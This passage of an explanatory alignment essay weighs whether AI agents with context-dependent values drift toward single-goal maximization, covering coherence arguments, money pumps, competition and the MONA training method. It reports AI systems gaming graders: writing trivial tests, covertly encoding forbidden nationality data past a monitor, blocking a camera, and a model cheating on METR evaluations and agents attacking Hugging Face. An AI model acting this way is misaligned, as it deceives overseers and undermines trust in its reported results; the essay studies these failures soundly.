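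Other people also do much of the correcting. They complain about cancelled dinners, refuse to lend money to gamblers and pass laws against dangerous drugs. Absolute rulers are an imperfect test of what happens when nobody can object. Some have governed with moderation, but others have killed enormous numbers of people, so ordinary human values don't guarantee restraint in someone with that much power.

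Developers could supervise an AI system more closely than anyone supervises a person. They can record everything it does, test copies of it in new situations and restore an earlier version if it changes for the worse. But supervision would have to keep pace with the system's decisions, and the developers would need to recognize a bad change even when the metrics they were watching had improved.

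## Would reflection or competition turn contextual values into a single objective?

Many pessimists grant that a trained agent may start out with contextual values but doubt that it would keep them. It might reflect on its values and replace them with one explicit goal, remove inconsistencies that keep it from getting what it wants, or lose out to agents that maximize. These pressures could well make an agent's choices more consistent, but they don't clearly lead to a single narrow goal, and studies of current models give mixed evidence.

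### Working out what a value is for

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, made the case for reflection in a comment on Turner's essay about value-child, the boy who cares about working hard. Suppose a pandemic closes the boy's school and he goes to live with his grandmother on a tropical island. He learned his good habits in classrooms, where friends distracted him with video games. Now he is distracted by cake, the sound of the sea and recorded lectures that he can watch tomorrow. With only his old habits, he might waste weeks before he formed new ones. Ruthenis expects him to do better by making hard work an explicit goal, looking out for new distractions and planning around them.

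To do this, the boy has to find out what he values. He can notice when his hard-work shard influences him, imagine how it would affect him in other situations, and conclude that its purpose is to make him work hard. "How hard I am working" then becomes a concept in his picture of the world, and he can try to maximize it in any setting. Ruthenis thinks that a mature agent would do this with all its values and eventually combine them into one utility function.

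The combination might look very different from the original values. Ruthenis imagines a kind person who starts with separate impulses to avoid killing, cheer people up and be a good friend. The person decides that these all serve the general welfare, becomes a utilitarian and does extreme things for the greater good. Similarly, an AI that began with a shard for keeping humans around might decide that the shard served a more abstract purpose that doesn't require humans.

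Foster replied that the boy's shards would still be making the decisions, since he would adopt hard work as a goal only if something in him already favoured doing so. He and Ruthenis discussed the example of someone who fears spiders but agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. The person never pictures the house in detail, so the fear stays inactive until they wake with a spider on their nose. Ruthenis said that someone with an explicit rule against spiders would have thought to check. Foster accepted that an agent could learn to check, but said that finding spiders would matter only if something in the agent objected to them. Otherwise it would note that the house has spiders and carry on planning.

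They also disagree about how minds plan. Ruthenis thinks that brains and advanced AI systems contain a general planning algorithm that could serve any goal. Foster thinks planning consists of shards responding repeatedly to their own outputs, much as a language model plans by writing text and then reading it. If he is right, there is no separate planner that could displace the shards.

The haunted house example shows why an agent would benefit from applying its values in unfamiliar situations, but not that it would maximize them. A person can apply "no spiders" everywhere as a constraint that many plans satisfy, while still caring about friends and bets. Merging every value into one objective is a much larger change. Ruthenis expects a superintelligent agent to make it because the agent could do so accurately and would become more effective. Foster doubts that the agent's existing values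 would favour the change. For example, someone who values time with their family would be unlikely to spend years away from them working out a complete ranking of possible futures.

Foster also suspected that children who care about not killing and being good friends rarely abandon those values when they adopt a moral theory as adults. Ruthenis answered that most people don't take their theories very seriously, while a superintelligence would. Human history can't settle this, because it includes both philosophers who live ordinary lives despite holding a demanding theory and fanatics who do what their theory demands.

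### Wrapper-minds

Ruthenis calls the end point of this process a wrapper-mind. The term comes from nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022) and means an agent whose whole intelligence serves a fixed goal that its thinking cannot change. The essay contrasts this with a person who loves spaceships at eight, engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. A wrapper-mind with the eight-year-old's goal might realize that its idea of a spaceship was confused, but it would keep pursuing spaceships as the eight-year-old understood them.

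According to nostalgebraist, people's values have to be open to revision because they concern things in the world, and people's understanding of those things changes. For example, parents may say that they love their child unconditionally without having considered a machine that replaces the child's mind with Napoleon's. When they learn about the machine, they have to work out what they loved. Nostalgebraist infers that superintelligent AI need not be a wrapper-mind, since people are not wrapper-minds and most machine learning models don't appear to be either. These examples are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a fixed goal, but they provide little evidence about agents far more capable than people, which are the ones Ruthenis has in mind.

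The ability to change goals doesn't make an agent safe either. Donald Hobson, commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, described an AI that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and then switches to staples. Its goal depends on what it observes, but it would still be unsafe. An agent that revises its values roughly as thoughtful people do would help, but that is a much more specific requirement than having no fixed goal.

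### Value systematization

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes a more gradual change, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarianism is his clearest human example. Somebody who values honesty for its own sake may conclude that it matters only because it increases welfare, and start lying whenever lying would increase welfare more. Shard theorists often describe an agent's decisions as negotiations between its values, and Ngo points out that such negotiations could leave some values with almost no influence.

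An AI could systematize its values in helpful or harmful ways. If it cared about obedience and human morality, it might come to care about doing what people would want under ideal conditions. If it was curious and liked gaining tools and resources, it might come to want power over the world. Its early values could produce acceptable behaviour for a long time, so developers might not see how those values were developing until a situation made the AI think harder about what it wanted.

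The desire for simplicity competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the desire to keep one's existing values and goals. People systematize their morality but seldom their taste in food. He suspects that early advanced AI systems would be more conservative than people, because they are larger and learn from more data, and so have less need to simplify. An AI that began with recognizable values would also find the goal of filling the universe with some tiny molecular shape alien, and would hesitate to change so much. Values can also become narrower. An AI that wants resources in general may end up wanting only money if developers then train it where money is the only resource.

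One commenter asked why an agent that values several things for their own sake would replace them with the simple idea that connects them. The agent could instead use that idea as a shortcut and keep checking the results against its original values. Ngo replied that the original values often don't give an answer. A person who cares about honesty and kindness may not know whether a misleading silence counts as a lie, or what to do when the truth would hurt. A broader value can settle such cases, although it may also change what the person thinks honesty is.

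Ngo accepts that his account is speculative. Another reader suggested that the agent could follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people often do. This works well enough for a single decision, but over a series of decisions it can lead the agent to undo its own work. Many arguments that advanced agents will maximize start from such losses.

### A money pump and how to avoid it

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy four conditions. The condition most relevant to contextual values is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. According to coherence arguments, an agent that violates the conditions will sometimes choose a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have chosen.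 A sufficiently capable agent would presumably stop doing that, and so would come to behave like a maximizer.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that no theorem establishes the first part of this argument. The best-known theorems either don't mention self-defeating choices, concern beliefs instead of preferences, or assume completeness from the start. He also explains why completeness is a substantial assumption. Someone who has no preference between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar, which shows that they were indifferent. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

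A dealer might exploit such a gap. Suppose a collector owns the egg and has $1,000, and even $50 would not settle her choice between the egg and the album.

1. The dealer offers her the album in exchange for the egg. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept.
2. The dealer offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and $50. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg with $50 less, so she may accept again.

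She now has the egg and $950, but she prefers what she started with. The two offers form a money pump, and if the dealer repeats them three more times, she loses $200 in total.

*There are no coherence theorems* gives a simple policy that prevents the loss: never choose anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. The collector turned down the egg with $1,000 when she took the album. The egg with $950 is worse, so she refuses the second offer and keeps the album. She loses nothing and acts against none of her preferences, because she never preferred the egg with $950 to the album. Her preferences are still incomplete.

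Thornley proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up options only if at least one of the outcomes ahead is no worse than anything it is giving up, and it can choose that outcome when it gets there. An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming can still lose money, but the cause may be its ignorance rather than its preferences.

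The policy does make the agent's choices depend on its history. A collector who had inherited the album and never owned the egg could pay $50 to swap it for the egg without breaking the rule. Someone who watched only one sequence of offers might conclude that the collector valued the album more, but in another sequence she might keep the egg and refuse to pay for the album. A complete ranking can describe her choices within each sequence, but no single fixed ranking describes her choices in all of them.

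This is a strong reply to the claim that every agent must maximize expected utility or throw away money, but it doesn't show that advanced agents will have incomplete preferences. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments describe a pressure toward goal-directed behavior. An agent that notices it is losing things it cares about has a reason to change, even if no theorem says exactly what it must become. The strength of the pressure depends on the losses, so a collector who meets a crooked dealer once in ten years has little reason to change her values.

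Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour is compatible with maximizing expected utility if the utility function can refer to the agent's entire history. For example, a robot that twitches forever maximizes a function that rewards twitching. So even an agent with perfectly coherent preferences need not want to control the world. Arguments about coherence are worrying only if there is also reason to think the agent cares mainly about distant outcomes.

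### Contracts between an agent's values

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a different argument for completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can behave like a committee in which every member has a veto. Wentworth had earlier defended this as a model of agents without utility functions, but he and Lorell argued that the members would have a reason to sign contracts with one another, and that these contracts would push the committee towards a single utility function.

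Suppose a foundation cares about art and health but has no exchange rate between them. It expects one of two projects to come up next year, each with a 50% chance.

| Project | Effect on art | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | +10 | −1 |
| Clinic | −1 | +10 |

If each side keeps its veto, the health side rejects the museum, the art side rejects the clinic, and neither project goes ahead. If they agree in advance to accept whichever project comes up, each side expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Both sides do better under the agreement, so the foundation's preferences favour it, and afterwards the foundation behaves as if it had an exchange rate between health and art.

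More kinds of projects give the two sides more possible agreements. If they can also use lotteries, any plan that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other maximizes some weighted sum of art and health. This standard mathematical result makes Wentworth and Lorell's argument harder to answer than the money pump. The collector can avoid losing money by remembering what she turned down, but the foundation's vetoes make it miss opportunities that both sides want.

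The agreement above fits a wide range of exchange rates between health and art. The foundation would accept both projects if it valued a unit of health anywhere between a tenth and ten times as much as a unit of art. This range would narrow only if there were more projects on which both sides could gain by trading. The two sides also have to agree before they know which project will come up. Once the museum has been proposed, the health side expects only a loss and would like to withdraw, so the agent needs some way to hold itself to the agreement.

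Contextual values may not be able to bargain like this. The model assumes that each side has a stable utility function and can evaluate every contract. A shard that is active only at dinner might never consider a contract signed at breakfast, and might not keep to it. More reflective agents would probably make more such agreements, but the argument depends heavily on the assumption that each side already maximizes something. In a 2023 reply to this line of argument, Sami Petersen described formal choice rules that let an agent avoid clearly worse plans without completing its preferences.

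Even if the contracts worked perfectly, the result would include both art and health. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Pope similarly thinks that maximizing expected utility would, for a person, mean following a negotiated balance among all their values rather than pursuing a simplified version of one. The objective might still omit something that mattered to other people, because the negotiation includes only values the agent already has.

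### Training, competition and successors

In a later essay, Ruthenis argues that training itself pushes agents towards a single goal. Developers update an AI system whenever it falls short by some measure of success. A collection of habits may be enough if they train it in only a few settings, but if they keep placing it in very different and unfamiliar ones, any fixed collection of habits will eventually fail, and so will any goal that only usually agrees with the measure. Ruthenis concludes that sufficiently varied training would produce an agent that pursues the measure itself, or something close to it, and treats everything else as a distraction.

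Foster replied that training rewards behaviour and doesn't determine the motive behind it. An agent that wanted something else could work out what the developers reward and do it for as long as necessary. An agent could also avoid further updates by ceasing to explore or by escaping from the training process. And if the argument needs a trillion varied episodes, a capable agent might settle on other values long before completing them.

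Ruthenis then argued more narrowly that an autonomous agent must be able to invent new habits for situations it has never seen, and that whatever invents them must be aimed at the right goal. Foster agreed that capable agents need this ability but thought that contextual habits could supply it. One such habit might be to look for a way back to a familiar situation when in an unfamiliar one. Their disagreement depends partly on the separate question of how much planning difficult work requires.

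Competition could favour maximizers even if training does not. Suppose maximizers reinvest everything and grow by 12% a year, while agents with many values spend a little on other things and grow by 10%. If maximizers start with 1% of all resources, they would have about 6% after 100 years, 27% after 200 and 69% after 300. If they grew by 20% instead of 12%, they would have half of all resources after about 53 years.

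In this example, the advantage comes from reinvesting, and an agent with many values could also reinvest now and spend later. But this strategy can conflict with some values. An agent that cares about forests would lose much of what it cares about if it cleared them all and planted new ones 300 years later. Laws and alliances can also change which agents grow fastest, since others may refuse to trade with an agent that would take everything it could. Competition is most dangerous where the participants can't stop someone who ignores such limits.

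An agent might also choose to build a maximizer. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on nostalgebraist's essay, agreed that human values are nothing like a wrapper-mind's goal. But he expects that people, or AI systems like them, would eventually build wrapper-minds to manage the universe, because anything less efficient would waste enormous resources. This argument appeals most to an agent that already cares about using distant resources efficiently. An agent that mainly values its friendships might not mind the waste much. An AI could also get more done by deploying exact copies of itself, as Foster suggested earlier, which would be safer than building a maximizer.

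People could build maximizers too. One commenter sketched a short program that repeatedly asks a capable AI which action would lead to the most paperclips and then carries it out. Pope replied that this assumes an AI that can pursue any goal on request. He expected a system trained on many goals to end up with many goals, which its developers could not easily replace with a single goal. Developers now routinely run language models in loops of this kind, with the goal supplied as text, so the program looks more realistic than it did in 2022. But the models still refuse some goals, and their habits from training affect how they pursue others, much as Pope expected.

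### Are current models becoming more coherent?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money, and repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting the options in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies around an average. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the statistical model predicts that the language model will choose the outcome with the higher average 76% of the time.

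More capable models, as measured by a general knowledge test, had preferences that fitted this description better. They chose more decisively and rarely had cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes had less than a 1% chance of forming a cycle. The value that more capable models placed on a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions instead of being offered two options, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

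This is evidence that capable models give more consistent answers, but it is weaker evidence that their preferences are complete. The researchers treated decisive choices as a sign of complete preferences, but the models had to choose. The collector would also pick something if someone insisted. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, the researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changed, as in the egg and dollar example.

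Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised a related objection in *Randomness, Not Representation*. One of the most widely reported findings of *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries far more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues found that such results depended heavily on the format of the question, and that forcing the model to choose, without the option of a neutral answer, could make it appear to have a strong preference. Even if a model ranks sentences consistently, it may not pursue that ranking as a goal when it acts.

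*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same task many times and divided their error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes between attempts. It defines incoherence as the share of error due to variance. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half has the same bias but adds a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or 31%. A model that answers −3 and 3 equally often has an incoherence of 100%, because its answers average 0 and all its error is variance.

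The researchers tested several reasoning models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In every case, failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for before they learned to pursue it reliably.

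Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is reasonable for models like those they tested, but higher incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, doesn't mean more erratic behaviour overall. If the squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and the variance falls from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50% even though both have shrunk. An agent that consistently wanted something harmful could also fail at it in unpredictable ways while its abilities were limited, and become dangerous as its abilities improved.

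The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes during a long task. Neither study let a model reflect on its values and change them, so they are only indirect evidence about Ruthenis's prediction. A more direct test would be to let a model revise the instructions or training data for its successor over many rounds, and then check whether the successors had fewer and simpler values.

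### Values that govern how an agent promotes them

In *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer proposes a kind of agent that might remain stable without becoming a maximizer. He argues that rational people take part in practices, such as mathematics, rather than directing their actions at final goals. Each practice has its own standards for good actions, and actions that meet those standards help sustain the practice. A mathematician who wants mathematics to flourish will prove theorems, teach and ask interesting questions, and doing these things well is itself good mathematics.

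Virtues such as kindness have the same structure. A kind agent wants more kindness in the world, but it tries to bring this about in kind ways. It would not threaten people to make them treat each other better, whereas a maximizer of kind acts would if threats worked. Grietzer's agent cares about results, unlike one that only follows rules, but its value also limits how it pursues them.

This gives the agent a reason to resist the changes that Ruthenis predicts. If it considered becoming a ruthless maximizer of kind acts, it would judge that change by its present standard of kindness and count the ruthlessness against the change. Value-child protects his commitment to hard work in a similar way. On Grietzer's account, the agent can also think clearly about its value, apply it in new situations and try to spread it without turning it into a quantity to maximize.

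The agent still has to decide what to do when its virtues conflict, and Ngo would expect it to look for a simpler principle then. It also needs a good concept of kindness. If it learned that sedating unhappy people was kind, reflecting on its own standards would not correct the mistake. Grietzer's argument also doesn't remove the pressure of competition. A kind agent that refuses to threaten anyone may lose to one that is willing to, unless enough others refuse to deal with agents that make threats.

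## Do hard and novel tasks require optimizing for outcomes?

Hard and novel tasks seem to require some search for methods that produce a result. But the search need not cover every possible method, and an agent can search without caring about the result above everything else. How often the search turns up unwanted methods depends on how hard the task is to do honestly and how well people can check the output.

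### Why new obstacles favour goals

Habits are enough for familiar work. Someone who bakes the same cake every week can follow the usual steps and needs to think about the result only when something goes wrong. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that AI systems can't do large scientific projects this way. They have in mind work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Very few of the possible sequences of actions in such a project lead to success, and the project calls for many skills, including some that the system never practised in training. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

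1. Developers can say what would count as a cure, for instance that it removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. They can't list the actions that lead to one, because nobody knows them.
2. The project will run into obstacles that nobody can foresee, so the system can't learn a response to each of them beforehand.
3. The system therefore has to keep the outcome in view, examine each obstacle as it appears and work out a way around it.
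4. The successful strategies have little in common except that they lead to the outcome. The system's behaviour therefore looks like that of an agent choosing actions to bring the outcome about.

Preparing for everything would also waste computation. If a project could meet any of 1,000 obstacles and actually meets 20, preparing for all of them takes 50 times as much work as dealing with the 20 when they come up. If every pair of obstacles needed its own response, there would be another 499,500 cases to prepare for.

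Barnett and Gillen call such a system only approximately consequentialist, and they allow that it could also follow constraints. They also accept that AI systems can safely do useful work that lacks these features, such as writing fairly simple programs.

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, reaches a similar conclusion by defining wanting in terms of behavior. In his sense, an AI wants an outcome if it keeps producing that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, people might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. A long project in the real world is largely a matter of getting back on course after surprises, so a system that is good at such projects will want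 things in this sense. Soares admits that this is almost a tautology.

The definition doesn't specify where the wanting comes from or how long it lasts. One critic considered a language model that answers questions such as "How could I get X, given these obstacles?" The model might pursue nothing itself, but a program that carried out its answers would keep steering towards X. The user would have chosen X and could choose a different goal tomorrow. Soares thinks that an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals itself, and that answering questions would probably not be the main one. Turner replied by predicting that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing a novel with foreshadowing, without having a goal that they pursued across situations. This disagreement is about what a system does across different situations, so success at a single task,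 however long, can't settle it.

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model whose builder thinks it is too limited to do unlimited harm. When somebody asks how to get a great many paperclips, the model suggests a program that would run the model in a loop, like the one in the previous section. It suggests this because an agent is a very good answer to the question, not because it has a goal of making paperclips. Veedrac argues that the danger lies in the search for the best answer, and that agents are one of the things such a search finds.

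Readers of the essay disagreed about whether every highly optimized output is dangerous. One pointed out that a measurement accurate to the width of an atom is just a number on paper. Another answered that the number is safe because it leaves far less freedom than a plan or a program does.

### A research task from start to finish

Suppose a company asks an AI system to develop a paint that protects steel bridges from rust for fifty years. The company can't test a paint for fifty years, so it will accept one if samples survive 3,000 hours in a salt-spray chamber.

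| Stage | What the system searches | An unwanted option that would also succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Read about existing paints | Very little, since the usual methods work | None in particular |
| Test the known paints | Very little, since standard instructions exist | None in particular |
| Find a new paint, because every known one fails at the welds | Chemical mixtures | A paint that poisons the river |
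| Get the new samples into the chamber, which has no free slots for five months | Anything that gets them in | Cancelling other people's bookings |
| Pass the 3,000-hour test | Anything that keeps rust off the samples in the chamber | A wax that survives salt water but cracks in frost |
| Write the report | Very little | Leaving out the samples that failed |

The system could do the reading, the routine tests and most of the writing by habit. When every known paint fails, it has to search for a mixture that nobody has tried. Anything it finds will be a mixture, so the company at least knows what kind of thing to inspect.

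To deal with the shortage of slots, the system has to search over actions that affect other people. It could ask for a slot, pay for a chamber elsewhere, invent a faster test or cancel a rival team's booking. Any of these would get the samples tested. The wax is a case of extremal Goodhart, because chamber results predict rust well only for ordinary paints.

One reader of Soares's essay made a similar distinction. He found the argument plausible for planning, where surprises keep pushing a system off course, but was less sure about design. Real projects involve both. The company could let the system search freely among mixtures and leave the bookings to its staff, but then work would have to wait for a person to respond whenever the laboratory was delayed.

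### Can other values restrain the search?

Shard theorists can accept that the system searches. In Turner's sketch of a planning agent, the agent's values direct its planning. A desire to finish the paint could start the search for a free slot, and concern for colleagues could rule out cancelling their bookings.

Human scientists already work in roughly this way. They make discoveries that nobody could have specified in advance, and most of them don't treat fraud as an option, but some do. In a 2009 review of surveys, Daniele Fanelli found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, and up to a third admitted to other questionable practices. They did this even though colleagues could check their work and they had careers to lose.

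Barnett and Gillen doubt that simple constraints would restrain a system that searches capably for plans. They call a constraint shallow if it is easy to state but doesn't serve its purpose once a system looks for ways around it. A rule against false statements permits misleading true ones, and a rule against doing anything that recognizably kills people would do little to stop a determined murderer. Deeper constraints, such as not manipulating someone, usually refer to outcomes, like whether the person ends up with less accurate beliefs. They think such constraints are difficult but not impossible to specify.

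Much depends on whether the constraint shapes the search for plans or only filters the results. If the system searches for any way to get the samples tested and then discards plans that break a rule, it will keep generating plans until one gets past the rule. Somebody who cares about their colleagues, by contrast, rarely considers cancelling those colleagues' bookings. This is Turner's point that values influence what an agent thinks about next. It has the same limit as before, because the agent's values have to help it recognize kinds of harm it has never encountered.

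A value that restrains the system on easy tasks can also fail to restrain it on hard ones, where honest methods are less likely to work. Suppose the system values finishing the paint at 100 and, out of concern for colleagues, values cancelling a booking at −5. If the honest approach has a 99% chance of success and cancelling would raise this to 99.9%, the expected gain is only 0.9, so the system leaves the booking alone. If the honest approach has a 30% chance and cancelling would raise it to 60%, the expected gain is 30, so the system cancels. To prevent this, its concern for colleagues would have to be more than six times as strong, or it would have to rule out cancelling whatever the gain.

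### Bounded results and rules about actions

An agent that maximized the amount of rust-free steel forever could always benefit from more resources. The company's request is fulfilled once one paint passes the test, so the system has much less reason to seek power.

However, giving a system a limited goal doesn't limit the means it uses to reach it. A strict maximizer could keep raising the probability of success, like Yudkowsky's machine that builds helpers to guard a full cauldron. Even a system that stops at the first success can do harm before it succeeds. The company can restrict the time, money, equipment and types of action the system can use, but each restriction will also rule out some useful plans.

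The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences about future states from other preferences. Barnett and Gillen make a related distinction using mutual information, the measure that appeared in the theorem about catastrophe. Let a stand for the system's actions, s for the state of the world some time later and g for whether the system has achieved its goal. A purely consequentialist goal satisfies

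I(a; g | s) ≤ ε

for some small number ε. Once an observer knows the later state, learning what the system did reveals almost nothing more about whether it achieved the goal. If the goal is that a durable paint exists next year, cancelled bookings make no difference to it.

For a constraint c, such as "don't cancel other people's bookings", the condition is

I(s; c | a, s₀) ≤ ε

where s₀ is the situation in which the system acts. Once an observer knows the situation and the actions, later events reveal almost nothing more about whether the system complied. Many tasks combine the two. In chess, the rules about legal moves are constraints and checkmate is an outcome. Barnett and Gillen expect powerful systems to have both, with the outcomes driving most of the problem-solving.

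A reader objected that this scheme leaves out goals that refer to a concept the system keeps refining. The paint system might aim for research that the company would endorse, and as its abilities grew, it could learn more from people's reactions about what the company would endorse. Such a goal might hold up better than a fixed rule if those people understood what the system had done.

### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

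Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to train systems that plan ahead only in ways that make sense to people. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow it. An early action that weakens a later check therefore gets credit for the reward that slips through. MONA reinforces each action only for

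immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to.

For example, suppose a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge rates whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, so trivial and thorough tests both get a reward of 0.09. The program then gets 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the total reward, which is 0.69 for thorough tests and 1.09 for trivial ones, so it reinforces trivial tests over thorough ones. MONA trains that step only on the judge's rating, which is the same for both, so it does not reinforce one over the other.

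Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on elementary Python problems. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on those tests. The model was already too good at the problems for training to show much improvement, so the researchers had to tell it at the start to act as a bad programmer. They think this affected what it learned.

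In their other experiment with a language model, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the sign of an applicant's cash flow matched the right answer 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant, whom it was supposed to reject, than for a Welsh one. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality. The model almost never triggered the monitor, so the encoding would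 have been hard to catch by reading the summaries.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to cover the camera's view with one block so that it could score with both. With MONA, the agent pushed in a single block and finished. The approval came from a policy that already behaved as the researchers wanted. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well.

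The method fails if the approval depends on real outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through its tone. To prevent this, an overseer has to judge whether a step looks useful and ignore whether it later works.

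That restriction also limits what MONA can achieve. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have produced it, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. The experiments give little evidence of how large this loss would be in real research. The reward that MONA missed came from writing trivial tests, using forbidden information and blocking a camera, and none of the tasks offered an honest strategy that was too clever for people to understand.

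MONA can still do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, a system trained perfectly with MONA earns at least as much as the expert. An overseer can also approve steps they could not have thought of. In the paint project, a chemist might approve an unusual mixture after the system explained why it should stick to welds, but would be unlikely to approve cancelling a booking.

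MONA would not stop a trick that needs only one step. In the programming experiment, for instance, a model could write a program that looks up the expected answers to the tests. MONA also does not remove goals that a system has acquired elsewhere. Because of its drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They expected it to become useful once AI systems could exploit rewards in ways that people could not detect.

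### Cheating on long software tasks

By 2026, exploiting the grader had become a practical problem for organizations that evaluate AI models. One of them, METR (2026), tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

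| How METR counted the attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so the tasks are a poor guide to very long horizons. Still, the large gap between the top and bottom rows shows how much a system's apparent ability can depend on whether somebody notices the cheating.

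METR detected cheating in every attempt at several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it had no data for those tasks once it excluded attempts with cheating. This fits the idea that cheating becomes more attractive as honest work gets harder. But long tasks may also have more bugs to exploit, and METR's results don't separate these explanations. METR also thinks the instructions a model receives can affect how often it cheats.

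Agents seeking a high score on a bounded task can act well beyond that task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

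OpenAI's mathematical results are the best evidence that AI systems can do hard and novel work without this kind of failure. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company published 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, after an unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says that the manuscripts solve or make significant progress on hundreds of open problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* describes an earlier release in which every problem had been open for at least ten years.

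Many of the proofs are available in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If a system searches through millions of arguments for one that Lean accepts, it will almost always find a valid proof of the statement it was given. Searching equally hard for an argument that convinces a human reader is riskier, because the search may find one with a subtle mistake instead. When OpenAI submitted proofs to a mathematics challenge in February, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that they were hard to verify without expert review.

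Not all of the October results are of this quality. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that nobody had independently verified the claims, and that OpenAI expected problems in some results without Lean versions.

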